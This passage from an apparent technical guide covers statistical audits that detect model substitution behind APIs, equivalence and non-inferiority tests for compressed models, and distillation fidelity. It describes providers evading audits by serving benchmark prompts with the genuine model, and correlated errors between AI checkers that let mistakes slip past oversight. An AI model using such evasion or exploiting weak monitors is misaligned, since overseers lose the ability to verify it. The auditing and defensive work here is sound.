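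On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both found that Llama 3.2 3B on two providers, Nebius and Novita, differed from the local copy in at least 94% of trials. But for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test found a difference every time, while the rank test found one only 19% of the time. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position and invalidated the Hamming comparison. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%.

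### Tests that need only one token

Some APIs return text along with the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" several times, request a single token each time, and record these log-probabilities. They then average the values for each candidate token and compare the averages from two periods with a permutation test.

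Training usually changes all of a model's weights, so even a prompt unrelated to the training can reveal the change. In experiments on five models, one method that uses this detected changes as small as a single step of further training. On average, a modified model produced a larger test statistic than an unmodified one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with this method and $146 with the MMD test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found likely changes, including nine across Fireworks' 14 endpoints.

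The method cannot distinguish a new model from a software update. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

Auditors can identify a model from its answers to a few well-chosen questions, even when the API returns only text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes fingerprints of 165 models, built from one-token answers in four languages. With about 120 such answers, false alarms and missed substitutions each occur 10.6% of the time when the auditor sets the threshold to make them equally common. This equal error rate falls to 7.3% with the full set of questions, which may be low enough for choosing which services to investigate but is too high for accusing one of fraud.

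*KBF* looks for questions that the official service answers consistently and a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions its developers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

### When a provider swaps only some requests

A provider can save money with less risk by sending only a fraction ρ of requests to a cheaper model. This is partial substitution, and the customer then receives a mixture:

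R = (1 − ρ)P + ρQ.

If a provider swaps a fraction ρ of requests, the discrepancy between the genuine model's replies (P) and the API's replies (R) is only ρ² times that between P and the substitute's replies (Q), because the MMD behaves like a squared distance. For example, if the genuine model says "yes" 70% of the time, the substitute says it 50% of the time, and the provider swaps 10% of requests, the API says "yes" 68% of the time. The discrepancy is then 0.0008, compared with 0.08 if every request were swapped, and an auditor would need about 8,400 replies from each system for 80% power, instead of 90.

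In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from large Llama models with replies from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time. That was no better than chance, since the test's significance level was 5%.

Cai and colleagues point out that the provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and answer them with the genuine model, while using the cheaper one for all other requests. Asking the model what it is does not help much either. In their experiments, models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama usually changed its answer.

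### How API-TAIL looks for atypical replies

Mei and colleagues published API-TAIL, a test for partial substitution, in October 2026. It counts individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, rather than comparing averages. The auditor sends one request per prompt and needs a local copy of the claimed model, but not log-probabilities from the API.

The local copy first calculates the surprisal of each token in a reply, which is −ln q if the copy gave that token probability q. In the textbook example of a four-word vocabulary, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, so their surprisals are 0.81 and 2.51. When the model chooses a word itself, the average surprisal is 1.21. The word "that" is therefore 1.30 more surprising than average, and "all" is 0.40 less surprising. The score of a whole reply is

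z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal at that point and σₜ² is its variance. The score measures how many standard deviations the reply's total surprisal is above what the model's own choices would produce on average. Small excesses add up over a long reply. If each token has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is on average 0.1 more surprising than expected, z is about 1.1 after 30 tokens and 4 after 400.

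An honest provider may run the model at an undisclosed temperature, which shifts the scores of all its replies. API-TAIL corrects for this with temperature alignment. It recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. A few replies from another model should still score unusually high after this correction, though they slightly affect the fitted temperature. In one set of tests, replacing 10% of the replies raised it from 0.498 to 0.567.

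The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3. A genuine reply would do so about once in 740 times if the scores followed a bell curve exactly. Real scores don't follow one exactly, so API-TAIL sets its threshold by simulation.

### A null hypothesis with many honest services

Honest providers choose many settings besides temperature. They may exclude improbable tokens, penalise words the model has already used, or add a system prompt. The null hypothesis therefore has to be composite, namely that the replies come from the claimed model under some combination of settings in a set C. Gao and colleagues used a simple version of this hypothesis, accepting either of two precisions.

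Mei and colleagues include between 16 and 19 combinations of settings in C. For each combination, they simulate 2,000 honest audits and find the count of atypical replies that at most 5% of the audits exceed. They use the largest of these counts as the threshold, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below about 5% for every combination in C, but not for settings that the auditor did not think of. In audits of 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

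A larger set C protects more honest providers but makes substitution harder to detect. In the yes-or-no example, suppose honest settings can produce any rate of "yes" between 60% and 70%. If partial substitution brings the rate to 65%, no test based only on this rate can detect it, however many replies the auditor collects.

### How well API-TAIL performs

Mei and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. No endpoint's rate was above 0.069. They judged the endpoints honest mainly from the providers' descriptions and a short check of whether the temperature setting worked, so they could not be certain that every provider was honest.

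To measure power, they mixed real replies from substitute models with locally generated replies from the claimed model. The table gives the power when 10% of 200 requests go to the substitute. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature, while long replies had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
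|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
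| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Models from another family are easy to detect, and the previous release of the same model is the hardest. When the replies are long and come from the developer's platform, API-TAIL's power to detect the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, never exceeds 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them answered by the older model. The same model is much easier to detect when an outside provider serves it, so detection depends on how the substitute is run as well as on its weights.

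The experiments cover substitution rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, but not 100%. If a provider replaced the model completely, all the replies would shift together, and temperature alignment might remove some of the evidence.

API-TAIL's own developers found that, on short replies, the MMD and rank tests had zero power against the main substitutes at a 10% substitution rate. They had adapted these older tests and recalibrated them for API-TAIL's composite null hypothesis, which neither was designed for in this form. They first gave the MMD test two replies per prompt, although its original design uses ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt also found zero power under the same null hypothesis.

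### Innocent causes of difference

Even with the temperature at zero, two services running the same model seldom produce identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding, and none of the replies exactly matched those from copies of the models run locally. One cause is batching, or processing several requests together, which made replies vary in the Thinking Machines experiment. Successive requests may also reach different types of processor. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that its log-probabilities fluctuated from one request to the next.

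Quantisation has a larger effect, and customers may disagree about whether it is acceptable. Only two of the nine providers in Gao and colleagues' audit disclosed any optimisation that alters the output.

Auditors can easily overlook differences in the text surrounding the prompt. Software places a customer's message inside a template before passing it to the model, and the standard template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date. Gao and colleagues compared token counts and found that the services were using the older Llama 3 template, which has no date. They used the same template for their reference, because the test might otherwise have flagged providers for the missing date.

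Decoding settings can cause an audit to wrongly flag the model's own developer. When Mei and colleagues removed penalties for repeated words from their set of honest settings, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate for the developer's own Qwen endpoint rose to 27% on short replies. The set includes a default system prompt but cannot cover every prompt a provider might write. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones.

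System prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest providers for substitution. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) proposes applying the MMD test to which software tools a model calls, instead of to its text. The method detected a substitution in all 630 pairs of models its developers tested.

### What a failed or passed audit means for a user

A detected difference may be too small for a user to care about. With enough data, a test can detect a change of one percentage point in how often a model opens with "Certainly". In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and differences in accuracy on coding tasks, with the MMD explaining about 39% of the variation. An auditor who only wants to detect differences that matter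 needs a test that tolerates differences up to a stated size.

Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Accuracy was 84% through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers in their audit. A user would have good reason to stop using those resellers, even without knowing whether the cause was another model or a faulty service.

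A pass may only mean that the test had too little power to detect the substitute, as with most 8-bit versions. It can also depend on which settings the null hypothesis treats as honest. API-TAIL includes 4-bit weights among these, so a customer who paid for full precision would learn little from a pass. A provider may also treat the auditor's requests differently from other customers'. Resellers can change models at any time, so Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass in one period does not guarantee the same service in the next.

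### Attestation and exact replay

Attestation provides evidence about the software that produced the replies, so auditors don't have to infer the model from the replies themselves. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter. This environment can issue a signed statement identifying the program and weights it has loaded, and the customer checks the statement against published values. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors support this for AI models.

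Hardware attestation slows a provider's server modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B with it, the server produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% fewer when handling one. The provider must agree to take part, and the customer must trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the provider. A closed model's developer would also have to publish an identifying code for its weights, though not the weights themselves. Attestation would then support the claim that the service runs particular weights, which tests of its replies cannot prove.

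Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but they are still too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition network.

Deterministic inference would make checking simpler for models with published weights. If the provider fixed the order of its calculations and disclosed its software, settings and random seed, an auditor with the same type of hardware could rerun a request and expect the same tokens. Any mismatch would show that something had changed, with no statistical test needed. This would also make partial substitution much easier to detect. If a provider sent 10% of requests, chosen at random, to another model and every substitute reply differed from the genuine one, an auditor who reran 30 requests would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

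## How can one show that two models are equivalent within a margin?

A developer who compresses or replaces a model usually wants to show that nothing important has changed. Finding no difference is not enough, because a small test, like the ten coin tosses described earlier, often misses a real one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, on the other hand, even an effect far too small to matter is statistically significant. An equivalence test avoids both problems by requiring evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin the tester declared beforehand.

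### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug. Let Δ be the new model's accuracy minus the old one's, and let m be the equivalence margin. The null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least the margin:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ m.

The tester checks separately whether the data rule out Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m, each at the 5% significance level. If the data rule out both, the tester can declare the models equivalent within the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. A tester with too little data now fails to show equivalence, instead of concluding it by default.

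In practice, the tester checks that the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −m and m. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at one end. Using two tests does not raise the risk of falsely declaring equivalence above 5%. If the new model is worse by m or more, the tester can declare equivalence only if the first test gives a wrong result, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the second test as well can only make a declaration less likely. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the general form of this argument.

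Suppose an old and a new model answer the same 1,000 questions. The new one gets 60 wrong that the old one got right, and 50 right that the old one got wrong, so its accuracy is 1 percentage point lower. The 90% interval for Δ runs from −2.7 to +0.7 points. It includes zero, so there is no significant difference, but it also extends below −2, so the test doesn't show that the models are equivalent within 2 points. The tester has too little data. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval runs from −1.9 to −0.1. This shows that the models are equivalent within 2 points, although the new one is probably slightly worse.

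*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small model that adjusts sound settings with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The margin was 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale, and the 90% interval for the difference between the models ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The models were therefore equivalent within the margin, but they were probably not equal, because the interval excludes zero.

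### How many questions a test needs

Give each question a score of +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is Δ. If the models are equally accurate, the variance of the scores equals the churn, because every disagreement contributes 1 and every agreement contributes 0. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, therefore calculates the number of questions as

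n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / m²,

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. With churn of 12% and a margin of 2 points, n is 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.02², or 1,855 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples this to 7,420.

Comparing the models question by question greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the tester treated the two sets of scores as independent samples, the same formula would require 7,722 questions for the 2-point margin. The number also depends on churn, not directly on how hard the questions are. In Singh's data, the typical churn is 14.0% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder test of science questions. The comparison therefore requires 2,164 questions on MMLU and only 749 on GPQA.

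The formula somewhat underestimates the number of questions needed, because it gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing, but equivalence requires both to pass. If the true difference is zero, both pass only about 60% of the time with 1,855 questions. To raise that to 80%, the tester has to replace 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the number to about 2,570. A true difference other than zero requires even more questions. If the new model is 1 point worse, only 1 point remains before the margin, and the tester needs about 7,420 questions.

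### Why opposite changes cancel

Churn also matters to people who rely on particular answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed churn as a measure for compressed language models and called the changed answers "flips". Xu and colleagues had defined a similar measure for an earlier type of model in 2021, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026). Dutta and colleagues tested six ways of storing weights in fewer bits on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

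The flips between right and wrong answers balance surprisingly well. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to models being less sure of their wrong answers. When Llama-2 70B answered an MMLU question correctly, the probabilities of its two most likely options differed by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. A small disturbance is more likely to reorder options whose probabilities are close.

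One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If a model gets 60% of questions right, changes at these rates would turn 3.0% of all answers from right to wrong and alter another 5.3% that were already wrong. If the remaining options were equally likely, a third of those altered wrong answers, or 1.8% of all answers, would become right. Dutta and colleagues find that the share becoming right is usually above a third because the options are not equally likely, which brings the gains closer to the losses.

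They argue that flips matter even when accuracy is unchanged, because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, GPT-4 judged the replies of compressed models with many flips to be noticeably worse.

### An audit of compressed models

In August 2026, Singh published the largest study of this cancellation so far. He collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, so churn was about five times the net change.

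In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

The records come from 2023 models that volunteers compressed and from later releases by one company, Neural Magic, now part of Red Hat.

| | Volunteers' versions | Company's releases |
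|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because a few pairs were both equivalent within the margin and significantly different. The company's models changed much less, but most of the tests were still too small to show either equivalence or a difference.

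Singh also examined 16 claims, published in research papers, model descriptions and software companies' documents, that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None came with a margin set in advance. Ten were supported only by words such as "negligible", and the other six by a result measured afterwards. The answers to individual questions on the tasks in each claim were not released, so no outsider could run a paired test.

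The claims may still be true. Five were reported with too little information to assess. For the other 11, Singh used a margin of 2 points and estimated churn from his own collection. By his formula, ten of these evaluations had enough questions and one fell just short, with 1,838 instead of 2,010. It would have had enough if churn was slightly lower than he assumed. However, an evaluation that only just meets the formula has about a 60% chance of confirming equivalence, as explained above.

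### When the ranking depends on a random draw

Engineers often have to choose between two compression methods. GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with each method, using the same five random draws of text from one source for both. He tested the compressed models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which gave eight combinations of model and test.

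In five of the eight, the better method changed from one draw to another. The median churn between the two methods was 12.7 times the difference in accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, for instance, the methods differed by only 0.58 points on average, but on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. Showing equivalence within 2 points would have taken 2,730 problems by Singh's formula, but he used 1,000.

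Reversals are expected when two methods are about equally good. If each draw favoured one of them at random, all five would agree only one time in 16. The experiment therefore shows that a single draw is a poor basis for choosing between close competitors, but it does not rule out ranking them. In six of the eight combinations, the ranking by average over all five draws was stable when Singh resampled the data. Three of the five reversals occurred on GSM8K, where the 1,000 problems were too few to measure such small gaps well.

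The study is a preprint by a single author, and its public records are not a representative sample of compressed models. Language-model agents extracted the details of the published claims, and Singh settled their disagreements without a second human reviewer. He corrected two errors that had left out part of the data. As he revised his rules, the number of claims below his threshold went from one to five, then to four, then back to one. He discloses these changes and has released his code and the answers from his experiment, so others can check the work.

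### Testing for a decline

Some developers mainly want to know whether compression has harmed a model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If both models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, 60 of 110 disagreements favoured the old model. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 110 tosses about 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a decline. With 240 of 440 disagreements, the probability is about 3%.

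Kübler and colleagues tried the test on compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B, using about 25,000 questions. One version, labelled FP8, had churn of 8.7% and no loss of accuracy. Another, which stored the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, had almost the same churn (9.0%), but its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which the test detected (p = 0.00002). For a larger model, the test detected a fall of only 0.3 points.

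They therefore criticise using flips to judge whether a model has become worse. Running the original model a second time flipped 1.3% of the scores, and changing its hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. Churn can still be useful, but a tester needs to know how many flips occur when the model itself hasn't changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, measures this noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders.

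A decline can be statistically significant and still fall within an equivalence margin. For the version that lost 0.79 points, the standard error that Kübler and colleagues report gives a 90% interval for the loss of 0.48 to 1.10 points. This version is worse than the original, but it would pass an equivalence test with a previously declared margin of 2 points and fail one with a margin of 1 point.

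### A sequential test with a tolerance

A developer who monitors a model continuously wants to stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch of replies produces too many false alarms, just as testing many features does. Richter, He and colleagues avoid this in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2025) by treating the test as a series of bets.

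Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates a behaviour such as toxicity from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier replies, looks for a pattern that separates the old model's scores from the new one's. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the two models' scores and ε is the tolerance, the largest distance between the two distributions of scores that the tester will accept. If the true distance is at most ε, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The tester reports a change if it does. For example, with ε = 0.0038 and a gap of 0.1 between φ(b) and φ(b′) on every prompt, the wealth would pass 20 after 33 prompts.

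In one experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B to different degrees. The test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

The null hypothesis here is that the change is within the tolerance, the opposite of the null hypothesis in TOST. The test can therefore show that a model has changed too much, but not that the change is within the tolerance. Richter and colleagues add that their test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden response to a secret phrase.

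### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of models that differ in how they route text through their internal parts. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in average surprisal per token, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate answers from ten chatbots against experts' reference answers. Among eight of the chatbots, all 28 pairs were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 of those were equivalent within 3. All eight had received low ratings, so equivalent models are not necessarily good ones.

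Researchers often base the margin on how much the scores vary. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* sets it at 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. Richter and colleagues derive tolerances from changes that people already accept. In one case, they use the distance between a model's toxicity scores under two sampling settings.

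Such grounds make a margin less arbitrary, but they do not show how much harm a difference would do. If a service answers a million questions a month, a fall in accuracy of 2 percentage points means 20,000 more wrong answers each month. The people harmed by those answers have the best reason to set the margin, whereas a seller benefits from a wide one. The right margin also depends on the purpose of the comparison. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 10 points to compare models' accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean. That may be enough to show that the language makes no large difference, but few customers would accept a replacement model that was 9 points less accurate.

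The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results. In the example with 1,000 questions, the interval ended at −2.7, so a tester who chose a margin of 3 points after seeing it would be certain to find the models equivalent. A tester without a margin can instead report the smallest one that the data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without declaring the models equivalent. Readers can then compare the bound with the difference they can tolerate.

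### Safety behaviours and joint claims

For many safety behaviours, only a change in one direction is a problem. A tester has no reason to reject a new model for helping with fewer harmful requests than the old one, so the tester can use a non-inferiority test, which keeps only one of the two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that the rate of helping with harmful requests has risen by at least m, and the tester rejects it if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the increase is below m.

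Margins for rare behaviours have to be small. A margin of 2 points would let a harmful rate of 0.1% rise to 2%, twenty times as high. If the developer allows an increase of 0.5 points and expects churn of 2%, Singh's formula gives a sample size of about 4,950 harmful requests. Because only one test has to pass, the power really is 80% if the two rates are equal.

A model can pass a single non-inferiority test and still be worse in ways the test doesn't measure. For example, a model that refuses everything would pass a test of harmful compliance, so the developer also needs to show that refusals of harmless requests have not risen. Adding tests for accuracy, several languages and several kinds of harm can easily bring the total to ten criteria.

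If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a new model that meets all ten criteria will pass every test only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 97.8% power per test, which for non-inferiority tests takes roughly 2.2 times as many items. The chance of passing all ten is higher if the results tend to rise and fall together, for example because the criteria use the same prompts.

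The tester does not need a stricter significance level for such a joint claim. If the new model truly misses even one criterion, the tester can wrongly declare equivalence only if the test for that criterion passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same argument applies to the two halves of TOST. Only someone who searches many behaviours for any difference needs the stricter level described earlier.

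### Agreement beyond chance

Low churn can give a misleading impression of how similar two models are. Two models that each get 90% of questions right, with unrelated mistakes, are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They agree on 82% by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

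k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. If the two models have churn of 6%, they agree on 94% of questions, so k = (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67. For two models that are each right half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same churn gives k = 0.88.

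Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, which uses the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency. It measures overlap in mistakes and is not a test of equivalence. For example, two identical models that give the right option a probability of 70% on every two-option question match 58% of the time, but chance agreement is also 58%, so their CAPA is zero.

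Overlapping mistakes matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues say that these correlations do not establish the cause.

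Replacing a checker can therefore weaken oversight even if the new checker is equally accurate. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and a checker raises an objection whenever its answer differs from the model's. The old checker is also wrong on 10% of questions, but it gives the same wrong answer as the model on only 1%. The new checker is equally accurate but gives the same wrong answer as the model on 7%. The two checkers would be equivalent on a test of accuracy, but seven times as many of the model's errors would pass without an objection.

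## How closely does a distilled model reproduce its teacher?

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to behave like a teacher model. The student often scores about as well as the teacher but gives noticeably different answers, so it may not pass all the tests described so far. How much the answers differ depends partly on what the developer trains the student to match.

### Three ways to imitate a teacher

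In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean train the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of on correct answers alone. Given a picture of a BMW, the teacher assigns a far higher probability to "garbage truck" than to "carrot". From this difference, which the correct label "BMW" doesn't include, the student can learn something about how the teacher generalises.

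For a language model, the loss at each token is

−Σ p(v) ln q(v),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number. In the textbook's four-word example, the teacher's probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A student that gave each word a probability of ¼ would have a loss of 1.39. The lowest possible loss is 1.21, which requires an exact match, and the difference of 0.18 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from teacher to student. Hinton and colleagues also raise the temperature of both networks during training, so that small probabilities count for more.

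"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained without distillation and 74 when distilled from the large one. When the researchers removed every 3 from the images used for distillation, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its overall bias against answering 3.

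A developer who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers. The loss is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer y. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) uses an approximation of the teacher's most probable answer. Other developers draw answers at random from the teacher.

Training on fixed texts differs from use, where the student has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it makes an arithmetic slip in the second line of a solution, and its training solutions contained no slips, it has never learned how the teacher would continue. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, therefore let the student write the replies. The teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student towards them. Averaged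 over three sizes of student, the improvements in summaries, translations and arithmetic were 1.7 to 2.1 times those from the usual methods. Those figures measure the quality of the outputs, not their similarity to the teacher's. According to Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ResOPD*, on-policy distillation is now a standard step at developers including Thinking Machines and DeepSeek.

The methods would establish different things if training succeeded completely:

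| What the student learns from | What a perfect match would establish |
|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities on fixed texts | Equal next-token probabilities at every point in those texts |
| Answers drawn at random from the teacher | Equal probabilities for every reply, given unlimited answers to each prompt |
| The teacher's most probable answers | The same favourite answer to each prompt |
| The teacher's probabilities on the student's own replies | Equal probabilities for every reply |

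All of this applies only to the training prompts, so these methods are designed, at most, to make the student match the teacher exactly on a stated prompt distribution. Training on the teacher's most likely answers is a weaker goal, because a student that always gave the most likely answer would have the lowest possible loss even if the teacher gave that answer one time in ten.

Engineering shortcuts can let the student differ even more from the teacher without penalty. A vocabulary can contain 250,000 tokens, so many systems send the student only the teacher's most probable tokens at each step. Suppose the teacher sends only "all" and "the", with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33, and the loss compares only their proportions. A student that gave them 0.22 and 0.165 would get a perfect score, although it gave the other tokens more than twice as much total probability as the teacher did. Yang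 and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is biased. Their own method corrects the bias by also using the teacher's probability for the token that the student sampled.

### What a small student gives up

A small network may be unable to represent the teacher's probabilities at all, and the loss then determines which errors it makes. Imagine a teacher that answers a question formally 49.5% of the time, casually 49.5% of the time and with nonsense 1% of the time. Suppose that the student can learn only one of two policies:

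| | Formal | Casual | Nonsense | Divergence from teacher to student | Divergence from student to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The usual loss minimises the divergence from teacher to student, which heavily penalises a student for rarely writing something the teacher often writes. This loss would select the broad student, which writes nonsense a third of the time. The reverse divergence penalises a student for writing what the teacher rarely writes, so it would select the narrow student. Agarwal and colleagues find the same trade-off in real models, where moving towards the reverse divergence often improves quality but makes the outputs less varied. The best choice of divergence depends on the task.

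The broad student is closer to the teacher in total variation distance (0.32, compared with 0.49 for the narrow student), but few users would prefer it. Even a sound measure of closeness can therefore rank two students in the wrong order for a particular purpose.

### Accuracy without fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, whether or not they are correct. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity separately from accuracy, mainly by how often the student and teacher gave the same top answer. They found that a student can do well with surprisingly low fidelity.

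A student can match its teacher closely on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, so that it was right about 85% of the time. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using hundreds of thousands of images. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes.

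On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger student network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80% of test images. With little extra training data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which required it to differ from the teacher on some images. More data brought its predictions closer to the teacher's but made it less accurate.

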